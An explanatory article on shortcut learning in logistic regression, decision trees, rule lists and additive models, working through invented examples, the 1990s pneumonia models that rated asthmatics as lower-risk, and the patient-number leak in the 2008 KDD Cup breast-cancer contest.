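# Shortcut learning in logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists and additive models

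## What a shortcut is, and how four kinds of readable model make predictions

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to base its predictions on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but mislead where people later use the model. Most research on it concerns deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind current image and language systems, but the best-known case is older than those systems and includes simpler models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how several models of pneumonia risk in the 1990s, including a plain logistic regression, learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Is dependence on misleading features particular to deep networks, or would any method that learns from correlations show it?

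Researchers disagree about which systems are prone to learning shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including laboratory rats and exam candidates, while Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) attributed the tendency to deep nonlinear architectures in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. One way to investigate is to study models without deep architectures: logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists and additive models. A small model of any of these kinds fits on a page or a few charts, so a person can see how it uses a feature instead of having to infer this from its behaviour.

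### Cue, core feature and shortcut

A program that sorts photographs into cows and other animals can classify many of them correctly by detecting grass, because cows graze and most cow photographs show grass. Geirhos and colleagues introduce shortcut learning with the example of a network that handles ordinary cow pictures well but fails when the cow stands on a beach.

The animal's outline is the core feature here. The user wants the model to learn the link between this feature and the label, which is the right answer attached to each example, and expects that link to hold when the model is used. Grass is a cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data through a link the user does not want the model to depend on. "Grass, therefore cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a cue, does well on data like the training data, and fails when the cue's link with the label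 changes or was never the link the user wanted.

That last clause covers cases where nothing changes between training and use. For instance, hospital records hold the outcomes of patients who received care. If the user wants to know how high those patients' risk would have been without care, the recorded label is the wrong measure, because it includes the effect of treatment. A feature can then predict the label well and still mislead the user about the untreated risk.

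The user decides which feature is core and which is a cue, because nothing in the data marks them as such. A user who wanted to find pasture in the same photographs would swap the two. Terms also vary across papers. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut feature" more narrowly, for a feature that predicts the label less well than the core feature but is easier for a model to extract. Here, "cue" covers both. A cue in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a given learner may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026) makes this distinction for text classifiers, where many attributes may correlate with the label but the trained model may exploit only some of them.

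### How the four models work

Suppose someone has recorded whether the animal in each of a hundred photographs has the outline of a cow, and whether the photograph shows grass. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cow's outline | Grass | Cows | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 36 | 1 |
| yes | no | 9 | 4 |
| no | yes | 4 | 9 |
| no | no | 1 | 36 |

The outline points to the right label in 90 photographs and fails in the rest because animals turn away from the camera or stand behind fences. The grass points to the right label in 80. The 20 photographs where the grass points to the wrong label show ten cows off the grass and ten other animals on it. They form the minority group, which is the set of training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label.

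Logistic regression gives each feature one weight and adds up the weighted features. The sum is on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence, so that zero means even odds. With two features,

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Fitting the model means choosing b and the weights jointly so that the labels in the training data come out as probable as possible. For the hundred photographs the result is

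log-odds of a cow = −3.58 + 4.39 × outline + 2.77 × grass.

An animal with a cow's outline on grass scores 3.58, a probability of 97 per cent. Without the grass, the score falls to 0.81, or 69 per cent. Each weight shows how much a feature changes the odds. Grass multiplies the odds of a cow by e^2.77, which is 16, and the outline multiplies them by 81. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) recommend logistic regression for "discovering the link between features or cues and some particular outcome". That is a good description, but the fitting criterion doesn't take into account which links the user would rather avoid.

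A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The algorithm starts with the whole pile of examples, tries each feature in turn, splits the pile on the one that best sorts the labels, and repeats the procedure inside each part until a part holds a single class or some stopping rule applies. It never revisits a split, and for that reason people call it greedy. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, measured "best" by information gain. A pile with p examples of one class and n of the other has an uncertainty, in bits, of

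I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)),

which is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a pure pile. If feature A divides the pile into parts holding pᵢ and nᵢ examples of the two classes, then

gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σᵢ ((pᵢ+nᵢ)/(p+n)) × I(pᵢ, nᵢ).

Quinlan's example has fourteen Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unnamed activity and five not, so the initial entropy is 0.940 bits. Splitting on the weather outlook reduces it by 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so outlook goes at the root. For the photographs, splitting on the outline reduces entropy by 0.531 bits and grass by 0.278, so the outline goes at the root. Within each branch, grass still reduces entropy by 0.105 bits, so the tree splits on it next. Cows make up 97, 69, 31 and 3 per cent of the photographs in the four leaves, the same figures that logistic regression gives.

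Quinlan also advised preferring the simpler of two trees that both fit the training set, because it is more likely to capture structure inherent in the problem. This protects well against patterns that arise by chance, but it does not stop a tree from using grass to identify cows, because the two really do occur together in these photographs.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction, with a default at the end for everything left over. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years: yes for men aged 18 to 20; failing that, yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, yes for anyone with more than three priors; otherwise no. Many programs build such lists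 greedily, as they build trees. Angelino and colleagues instead search for the list that minimises

R = (share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

and their program returns a proof that no list made from the candidate rules does better. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove errors on more than one per cent of the data to pay its way. For the photographs, "if outline, then cow; otherwise not" gets ten wrong and scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The same list with grass in place of outline scores 0.21. Adding a grass rule to the outline rule corrects no errors and costs another 0.01, so the best list leaves the grass out altogether. The proof of optimality concerns fit to the training data and nothing else, and Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are predictive only, since they are not causal models.

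An additive model keeps the sum of logistic regression but frees each term from being a straight line:

g(E[y]) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected value of the label, g is a link function (for yes-or-no labels, the one that turns a probability into log-odds), and each fⱼ is a shape function, the curve the model learns for one feature, showing how much each value adds to or takes from the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a line, as Caruana and colleagues point out. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, which a line can always fit, so the additive model of the photographs makes the same predictions as the logistic regression. Its numbers are plus or minus 2.20 for the outline, plus or minus 1.39 for the grass, and b = 0, because modellers centre each shape function so that it averages zero over the data. The two models can differ when a feature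 has many values. If the note recorded what percentage of the picture is green, the curve could rise steeply up to 20 per cent and then go flat, whereas logistic regression would have to add the same amount for every extra per cent.

Some additive models, which Caruana and colleagues call GA2Ms, also include functions of feature pairs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can inspect as heat maps. The most widely available version is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as open-source software in *InterpretML*. It learns its curves from many small trees, training on one feature at a time in rotation and in very small steps. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per feature, adds the numbers and converts the total into a probability.

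The four models fall into two families. Logistic regression and additive models are sums, in which every feature with a nonzero term can affect every prediction. Decision trees and rule lists are chains of conditions, in which a feature affects only the examples that reach a condition testing it. Angelino and colleagues note that any tree can be rewritten as a rule list, and vice versa.

Three related models come up often in the evidence. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also scores examples with a weighted sum. If a line can separate the two classes, the SVM picks the line with the widest gap on either side, called the max-margin classifier. This is equivalent to picking the smallest weights that still separate the classes. If no line can separate them, the usual version balances a wide gap against a penalty for examples on the wrong side. A random forest grows many trees independently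 and averages their predictions. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the data and considers a random selection of features at each split. The average is steadier than any one tree, but no reader can follow hundreds of trees. Boosted trees are grown in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In ordinary boosting, each new tree searches all the features greedily for the next best split, according to *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021), whereas the explainable boosting machine takes the features in turn.

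### Optimal and excess reliance

The weight of 2.77 on grass is reasonable for these photographs. The outline is sometimes wrong, and grass carries information that the outline lacks, so a model that ignored grass would give worse probabilities. Optimal reliance on a cue is the weight that the most accurate possible rule for the training distribution would give it. If the outline were always right, grass would add nothing and its optimal weight would be zero. An ideal learner relies more on a cue when the core feature is measured less accurately.

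Excess reliance is weight beyond that, and it can come from the finite sample or from the learner. Another hundred photographs from the same farms would give a somewhat different table, and the fitted weight on grass would typically be about 0.8 above or below 2.77. The excess due to sampling shrinks as the data grow. The learner adds to the excess if its fitting method favours some features for reasons unrelated to how well they predict.

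Hermann and colleagues turned the distinction into a measurement:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They generated data from a known distribution of two features, so they could calculate the optimal classifier exactly. Then they ran both classifiers on 900 evenly spaced probe points and measured how far each one's decisions followed the shortcut feature rather than the core feature. Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut matters because the two features are correlated in their data, so even the optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. With real data, nobody knows the true distribution, and an estimate of optimal reliance is only as good as the model used to produce it.

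The best rule also depends on whether the user wants a yes-or-no answer or a probability. A rule that only has to answer yes or no can ignore the grass, because the weight on the outline always outweighs it, but the best rule for probabilities gives the grass a weight of 2.77. This is why the rule list and the logistic regression treat the grass differently, so the difference is not evidence that rule lists resist cues.

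Much of the dispute about deep networks depends on whether their reliance on a cue is optimal or excess. If a model relies on a cue no more than is optimal, any learner that fits the training distribution well will do the same, and replacing a network with a tree will not help. The remedy has to be different data, a different label or a person who overrules the model. If the reliance is excess and persists in large samples, the learner is the cause, and it makes sense to ask which learners are worse. Observing that a model used a cue is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

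### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Practitioners normally split the data at random, train a model on one part and score it on the other, called the held-out test set. This catches overfitting, where a model has fitted chance patterns in its training examples, but it misses shortcuts because a random split keeps the cue linked to the label in the same way in both parts.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task using outline, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. All three rules would do well on new images of the same kind, so you could not tell from such images, however many you had, which rule the network had learned. When the researchers broke the link between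 shape and location, the network's accuracy fell to chance level.

Many studies in this field report AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. On new photographs with the same proportions as the table, a model that uses only the outline has an AUC of 0.90, and one that also uses the grass has 0.95. The model that depends on the cue therefore scores higher on the ordinary test.

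The same thing happened with real features in an experiment by Tanaka and colleagues. They trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, using numerical features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so the researchers could stretch and squeeze those values, changing the features without changing the right answer. Their main model scored an R² (the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both, so anyone who chose between the two models by their scores on the original problems would have chosen the one that did worse on the stretched problems. The main model was a neural network, but a random forest and boosted trees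 gave consistent results. The comparison covers one pair of algorithms on 24 functions, and it became inconclusive when the researchers accounted for the chance that a different set of functions could have been drawn.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the grass can check by scoring the minority group separately. A rule that uses grass alone gets 80 per cent of the photographs right but all twenty minority photographs wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which models that over-rely on shortcuts can be accurate on average but no better than guessing where the cue is absent or reversed. The check only works if someone has thought of the cue and recorded it, and if the sample contains a minority group, which the stars and moons example did not.

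### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report can show that a certain kind of learner took a shortcut at least once, but not how often this happens or whether another learner would have done the same. Tanaka and colleagues call their main finding an existence result, which requires only one example. A study of a deployed system shows what a model does among real patients or customers, but the cause is hard to isolate because many things vary at once, including clinical practice and record-keeping.

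Theorems explain why a learner must rely on a cue, but only under their assumptions, which can be very restrictive. Hermann and colleagues, for example, analysed neural networks by assuming two layers, data with very little spread and an approximate formula for the network's behaviour. In controlled experiments, researchers train different learners on identical data, so they can attribute any difference in results to the learner. However, they have usually planted the cue themselves and chosen its strength, so these experiments don't show how common such cues are in ordinary data. User studies test whether people who read a model notice its shortcuts and correct them. These studies help to assess the value of readable models but provide almost no evidence about where shortcuts come from.

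## The pneumonia models that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of treating a patient in hospital at 18 to 28 times that of treatment at home. For the project, called Cost-Effective Health-Care, the researchers tried logistic regression, rule learning, neural networks and several other methods. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues hoped for a model that needed only a few key findings and that a doctor could work out on paper.

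The main data set covered 14,199 adults who caught pneumonia outside hospital and were treated in one of 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinical experts picked 46 features they thought might be related to mortality, including age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The label was death in hospital. Patients who left alive, or who were still alive in hospital after 60 days, counted as survivors. In all, 1,542 patients (10.86 per cent) died.

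Everyone in these data received hospital care, so the records don't show how any of them would have fared at home. Ambrosino and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, worked around it by explicitly assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home.

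### The asthma rule and the decision not to use the neural networks

The rule learner worked in two stages. One program searched the training data for if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of these rules and penalized predicting low risk for a patient who died up to 80 times as heavily as predicting high risk for a survivor. When a patient matched rules with conflicting predictions, the program added up the strength of the rules for each prediction and chose the prediction with the larger total. In a rule list, by contrast, the first matching rule decides.

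With the cost ratio set at 30, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died. That is about the 1 per cent that the project's clinicians were prepared to accept. A doctor using the model might send low-risk patients home, so the most dangerous rules were those that wrongly labelled patients low-risk.

According to Caruana and colleagues, one of the rules was HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the opposite. Caruana and colleagues' explanation is that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The project's logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

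The group wanted to run a clinical trial. The neural networks were the most accurate candidates, but the group decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might classify them as safe to send home, and nobody would know until it had done so.

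### How much accuracy the readable models gave up

Caruana and colleagues report that on one data set the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These numbers match those in the 2005 study, which used a second, smaller group of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Some of these patients had stayed at home. The study also used a broader label, "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

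| AUC, by number of training patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural networks | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much better with 800 patients than with twice as many. Cooper and colleagues suspected that their procedure for selecting variables was the cause, so the method's score of 0.77 is a poor guide to what it can do. The rule learner scored within 0.012 of the networks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

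On the 14,199 hospital patients, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. The 1997 evaluation compared eight methods by the share of patients who died among those predicted to survive, and all eight were within one percentage point of each other. A difference of one point is not trivial when the error rates are around 1 per cent, but the study was far too small to rank the methods. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably comparing logistic regression with any of the others would have taken at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million.

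The neural networks in the asthma story had a single hidden layer, only one layer more than a logistic regression, although people often bring up the story in discussions of modern machine learning. The 1997 network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The best model of 2005 averaged ten networks with 64 hidden units each.

### The 2015 reanalysis

Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to the same 14,199 patients, keeping the original split of 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and a boosting method called LogitBoost 0.849. The additive models scored highest, with 0.854 without feature pairs and 0.858 with ten pairs, and a doctor could read both chart by chart.

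The asthma term was negative again, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had remarked on in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it, but wanted further investigation before anyone changed the model.

The 1997 feature list makes these terms harder to interpret. One feature counts how many of ten listed conditions a patient has, including asthma and chronic lung disease. If a patient's only other illness is asthma, the count is one instead of zero, which raises the risk score, while the asthma term lowers it. The asthma term may therefore be negative partly because asthma is less dangerous than the average condition on the list. The count does not explain the chest pain term, but that feature appears to be the one the 1997 list calls "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp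 pain on breathing that often comes with the pneumonia itself. It may therefore have little to do with the patient's history.

### How treatment can reverse the sign of a feature

Assuming the intensive-care explanation is right, the following invented numbers show how a dangerous condition can end up with a negative weight.

| | Would die at home | Care received | Die in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
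| Asthma | 20% | intensive care | 5% |
| No asthma | 12% | ordinary ward | 11% |

Pneumonia patients with asthma arrive at the hospital with a higher risk of death. Doctors know this, so they send them to intensive care, which prevents three quarters of the deaths that would have happened at home. Other patients go to an ordinary ward, which prevents only a small share of such deaths. The hospital records who died, and those records become the labels used to train a model.

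The recorded log-odds of death are −2.09 for patients without asthma and −2.94 for patients with it, so a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would give it a weight of −0.85. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk at home, where the correct weight is +0.61. The weight of −0.85 is the optimal reliance for the training distribution, so training on more patients from that distribution would only make the estimate more precise.

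This is the treated-outcome problem, in which the label includes the effect of treatment. The better doctors are at identifying and treating high-risk patients, the lower those patients' risk appears in the records.

Using the model would also destroy the pattern it relies on. If doctors followed the prediction and sent asthmatics home, they would no longer receive the care that kept their recorded mortality at 5 per cent, and in the invented example one in five would die.

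The 2005 study shows how easily the problem can affect an evaluation. Its best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3 per cent) had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually treated 280 patients at home, five of whom (1.8 per cent) had a dire outcome. The network's lower rate doesn't show that it chose better than the doctors, because 132 of its 394 patients had been in hospital, and no one knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and assumed that the outcomes would have been the same. On that and several other assumptions, they estimated that following the network's recommendations could save about 1.5 billion dollars a year across the United States.

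The same mechanism may explain a pattern in a second model that Caruana and colleagues studied, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients who came in that often were on dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure that brings them in once or twice a week. They are seriously ill, but Caruana and colleagues think the constant care keeps them from being readmitted.

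### Why testing at another hospital would not help

People who doubt a medical model usually test it on patients from another hospital. This catches a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's equipment or record-keeping. It wouldn't catch the asthma rule if the second hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care, because asthmatics there would also die less often than other patients.

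A corrected model would score worse on this test. Suppose one patient in ten at the second hospital has asthma and the death rates are those in the table above. A model that uses only asthma, and has learned that it lowers the risk of death, has an AUC of 0.53 on the hospital's records. If the model is changed to predict a higher risk for patients with asthma, as a doctor needs it to, its AUC falls to 0.47, which is worse than chance.

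The pneumonia data came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, so one hospital's peculiar habits can't explain the pattern. Project member Michael Fine and other researchers used the same 14,199 patients to build a mortality score, the PSI, and Cooper and colleagues note that it predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the later data. That is good evidence that the score works for patients who receive the usual care, but it doesn't show what would happen to patients whose care changed because of the score.

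A hospital that put asthmatics on an ordinary ward would be more informative, because the negative link between asthma and death should shrink or reverse there. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would answer the question directly, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out in 1997 as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model, and comparing how their patients did.

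By 2005 they could cite a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model had reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial tests the right thing because clinicians can change the care in response to the model. But asthmatics are a minority of pneumonia patients, and a trial that compares average outcomes could easily miss harm to them unless the researchers analysed them separately.

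### Missing tests as a signal

The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded level of blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are failing. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the missing value reflects the doctor's opinion of the patient's health.

Such a signal is useful as long as doctors keep the same habits, but it could mislead badly elsewhere. If a hospital's laboratory closes at night, for instance, very sick patients who arrive at 3 a.m. might have no BUN result, and the model would rate them as lower-risk because of that. A deployed sepsis model that drew on clinicians' suspicions raises a similar problem.

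The pneumonia data are weak evidence that this happened, though. The database stores both normal and missing results as zero, and Cooper and colleagues warned in 1997 that nobody can tell the two apart. Any BUN level up to 29 counted as normal. The low risk at zero could therefore come mostly from patients whose tests showed healthy kidneys, which is a good medical reason to predict a lower risk.

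Heart rate is an example of why the coding matters. It is zero in 91 per cent of the records, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospitals take nearly everyone's pulse, so most of those zeros must be normal readings. A reader who took them for missing measurements would conclude that patients are safer when their heart rate is not measured.

Another problem is that each feature records the most abnormal finding from the patient's first 48 hours in hospital, although the model was meant to help decide whether to admit the patient. Ambrosino and colleagues thought that all the features would typically be available in an emergency department. However, the recorded values could come from a second-day test that a doctor ordered after seeing how the patient was doing. A model trained on them had more information than a doctor would have when deciding on admission.

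### How much of the story is documented

The asthma rule does not appear in the project's two early papers. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma as a feature but give only two sample rules, one about age and oxygen and one about blood pressure. Cooper and colleagues reprint the same two in 1997. The familiar version of the story comes from the 2015 paper, written about twenty years after the events, although Caruana had worked on the original project. There is little doubt that the pattern existed, because the additive model found it again in the same patients.

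The rule "asthma, therefore lower risk" compares asthmatics with everybody else, so it could be true just because the asthmatics were younger, even if neither asthma nor its treatment affected the risk. The additive model in the reanalysis has a separate term for age, along with 44 other features, and its asthma term was still negative. So age can't be the whole explanation, unless the model's terms capture its effect badly.

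The pneumonia networks are the best-known example of neural networks learning a dangerous rule, but nobody published evidence that they had learned it. Caruana and colleagues inferred it, reasoning that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the networks must have too. They are probably right, since the 1997 network had asthma among its inputs and was fitted to the same data. A simple check would have been to switch the asthma input on and off for each test patient and see which way the predicted risk moved. Neither evaluation of the networks reports doing this.

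The intensive-care explanation is the part of the story with the least evidence. Caruana and colleagues present it as fact, but they don't say how many patients had asthma, how many of those went to intensive care or how many died. Intensive care is also not among the 46 features, so a reader could not have found the explanation in the model. Caruana and colleagues also say, again without figures, that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Both claims may reflect sound clinical knowledge, but the rest of the story depends on them, because without them there is no reason to think that the negative weight is misleading.

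### Asthma and mortality in later studies

Later studies of hospital patients have also found that asthmatics die less often, which makes the treatment explanation seem less certain. Zein and Erzurum, writing for the Cleveland Clinic, analysed a national sample of US hospital stays from 2012. It included 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin and soft tissue infection. They excluded current and former smokers to avoid confusing asthma with lung damage from smoking. Patients with asthma had lower mortality related to sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The result held in four other data sets, for a total of nearly a million patients.

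Several findings fit poorly with the idea that intensive care saved the asthmatics. Their adjusted odds of entering intensive care were 0.80 times those of other patients (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.99), and their stays were shorter and cheaper. The reductions in risk also appeared in all three infections, although doctors have no obvious reason to rush an asthmatic with a urinary infection to intensive care.

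Zein and Erzurum suggest that some of the immune pathways that are overactive in asthma also help to clear bacteria quickly. This would make asthma itself protective, at least against death from sepsis. They did not measure immune responses in these patients, so the explanation fits the pattern but remains a hypothesis.

Another explanation is that doctors, as a precaution, admit asthmatics with milder infections than other patients. The asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill on average, which would explain why the study found that they had fewer deaths, fewer intensive-care admissions, shorter stays and lower bills. Adjusting for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses does not remove this difference, because none of these measures how severe the infection was on arrival.

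Castro, Leiva and colleagues (2025), in *Asthma and severe acute respiratory infections*, found an even stronger link between asthma and lower mortality among 415,711 patients in Brazil during 2022, many of them with COVID-19. After adjustment, the odds of death for asthmatics were 0.31 times those of other patients. The link was weaker among people aged 19 to 29 (odds ratio 0.69) and those aged 79 or more (0.72). They adjusted for whether patients entered intensive care and whether they needed a ventilator. If intensive care were the only reason for the lower mortality, this adjustment should have removed much of the link.

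This test has limitations, though. Patients who entered intensive care were much more likely to die, since doctors reserve it for the sickest, and a yes-or-no variable for intensive care cannot separate the benefit of the care from the severity of the illness that led to it. Castro and colleagues also studied only patients whom hospitals had reported as severe cases, so milder admissions could again account for part of the difference. They call for data on how well patients' asthma was controlled and whether they took their medication.

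Earlier case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, associated asthma with a higher risk of invasive pneumococcal infection, according to Zein and Erzurum. Asthma could still make people less likely to die of a serious infection once they are in hospital, even if it makes them more likely to catch one.

These findings don't disprove the account of what happened in the 1980s. Hospitals may have treated asthmatics quite differently by 2012, and sepsis deaths in the US sample are a different outcome from pneumonia deaths. But the association appears in two countries, in several kinds of infection, and even where asthmatics used intensive care less, which suggests that intensive care was at most part of the explanation. All of these patients were in hospital, so the studies don't show how asthmatics would have fared if a model had sent them home.

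### Shortcut, confounding or the wrong label

People describe the asthma case in different ways, partly because they have different questions in mind. The question for the project was P(death at home | x), the probability that a patient with features x would die if treated at home. The hospital records could only supply

P(death in hospital | x) = P(ward | x) × P(death | x, ward) + P(ICU | x) × P(death | x, ICU)

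where ICU stands for the intensive care unit. Home treatment does not appear on the right-hand side, because no patient in the data received it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not supply it, and neither would giving some of the existing patients extra weight. This is why "the wrong label" is the most precise description. It holds even if the story about intensive care turns out to be false, since death in hospital would still be a different quantity from death at home.

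Confounding is a less exact term here. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, but intensive care does not influence whether a person has asthma. Asthma leads to intensive care, which improves survival. Confounding does arise if someone uses the same records to estimate how well intensive care works, because asthma affects both the treatment a patient receives and the chance of dying. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would then be unfair.

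Whether the asthma rule is a shortcut depends on why asthmatics die less often. If they get better treatment, asthma is a cue, because the user never wanted the model to depend on how doctors respond to asthma. Asthma is also a cue if asthmatics are admitted with milder pneumonia, because the link then depends on how readily doctors admit them, which a model for admission decisions is supposed to change. If the immune system of asthmatics protects them, part of the link should hold outside hospital. Asthma would to that extent be a core feature, and a doctor who reversed its weight would make the model worse. The later studies have not settled why asthmatics die less often, so the usual view, that the rule was obviously wrong and a sensible reader would fix it, assumes an answer to an open medical question.

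The rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model work in different ways, but all of them associated asthma with lower risk because that association was in the labels. Relying on asthma was optimal for predicting those labels, and there is no sign that any of the models relied on it more than was optimal. The association would also have helped a deep network predict the same labels. The case therefore cannot show whether networks are more prone to shortcuts than simpler models when the label is the right one.

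A different label might have helped. The 2005 definition of a dire outcome was a step in that direction, because it counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, arrest or shock as a bad outcome even when the patient survived. An asthmatic whom intensive care had rescued from respiratory failure would no longer look like a low-risk patient. Asthma was among the variables available in that study, but neither the logistic regression nor the rule learner selected it, as one would expect if the old label had produced the asthma effect. But the models had only 1,601 training patients, some of whom had stayed at home, so the effect may also have persisted in a sample too small to reveal it.

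## Cues left in data sets by the way they were collected

The link between asthma and survival existed in hospitals before anyone collected the data. Other cues appear only when people assemble a data set, for example by merging records from two clinics or recording network attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. The label is usually correct in these cases. Whether a spot on a mammogram is cancerous does not depend on the patient's number, so changing the label would not help here, though it might have helped with pneumonia.

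### Patient numbers that predicted breast cancer

The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, was about breast cancer. The organiser, Siemens, supplied X-ray images of 1,712 patients for training, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had picked out 102,294 suspicious regions, of which only 623 were cancerous. It described each region with 117 numbers, which nobody explained to the contestants. The first task was to rank the regions by how likely they were to be cancerous. The second was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry.

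A team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University won both tasks. Perlich, Melville and colleagues plotted the data against patient identification numbers and saw that the numbers fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008).

| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
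| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 patients |
| above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The team suspected that the data came from several institutions, such as a screening clinic where few patients have cancer and a treatment centre where many do. The organisers later explained that they had combined different time periods to get more cancer cases. Merging produces a cue in the same way under either explanation. If tumours and healthy tissue look alike at every source, then

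log-odds(cancer | image, source) = evidence from the image + log-odds(cancer | source)

The last term is −0.58 where 36 per cent of patients have cancer and −4.60 where 1 per cent do. The odds of cancer are therefore 56 times higher in the first source than in the second, before considering the image. The best model for the merged data relies very heavily on the source. This term doesn't help a hospital that uses the model on its own patients, and it makes the probabilities worse if the model's estimate of the source is wrong for that hospital.

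The team divided the patient ID numbers into the four ranges and gave a linear SVM each patient's range as an extra feature. The contest scored the first task by the share of cancer patients found at rates of 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image. On held-out patients, the SVM found an average of 83 per cent of the cancer patients across those rates without the extra feature and 88 per cent with it (scores of 0.0834 and 0.0882 out of a possible 0.1).

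The cue helped much more on the second task. Without the patient number, the team's models typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so on the list of healthy people. With it, the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients, ranked by a logistic regression, and won by a wide margin.

People noticed the pattern in the patient numbers and deliberately added the number to the SVM's inputs, because the contest rewarded accuracy on data with the same flaw. A decision tree given the raw numbers might have found the pattern without help, since trees tend to favour columns with many distinct values. The result for the other 117 features is more worrying, because a model could pick up the cue from them without anyone's help.

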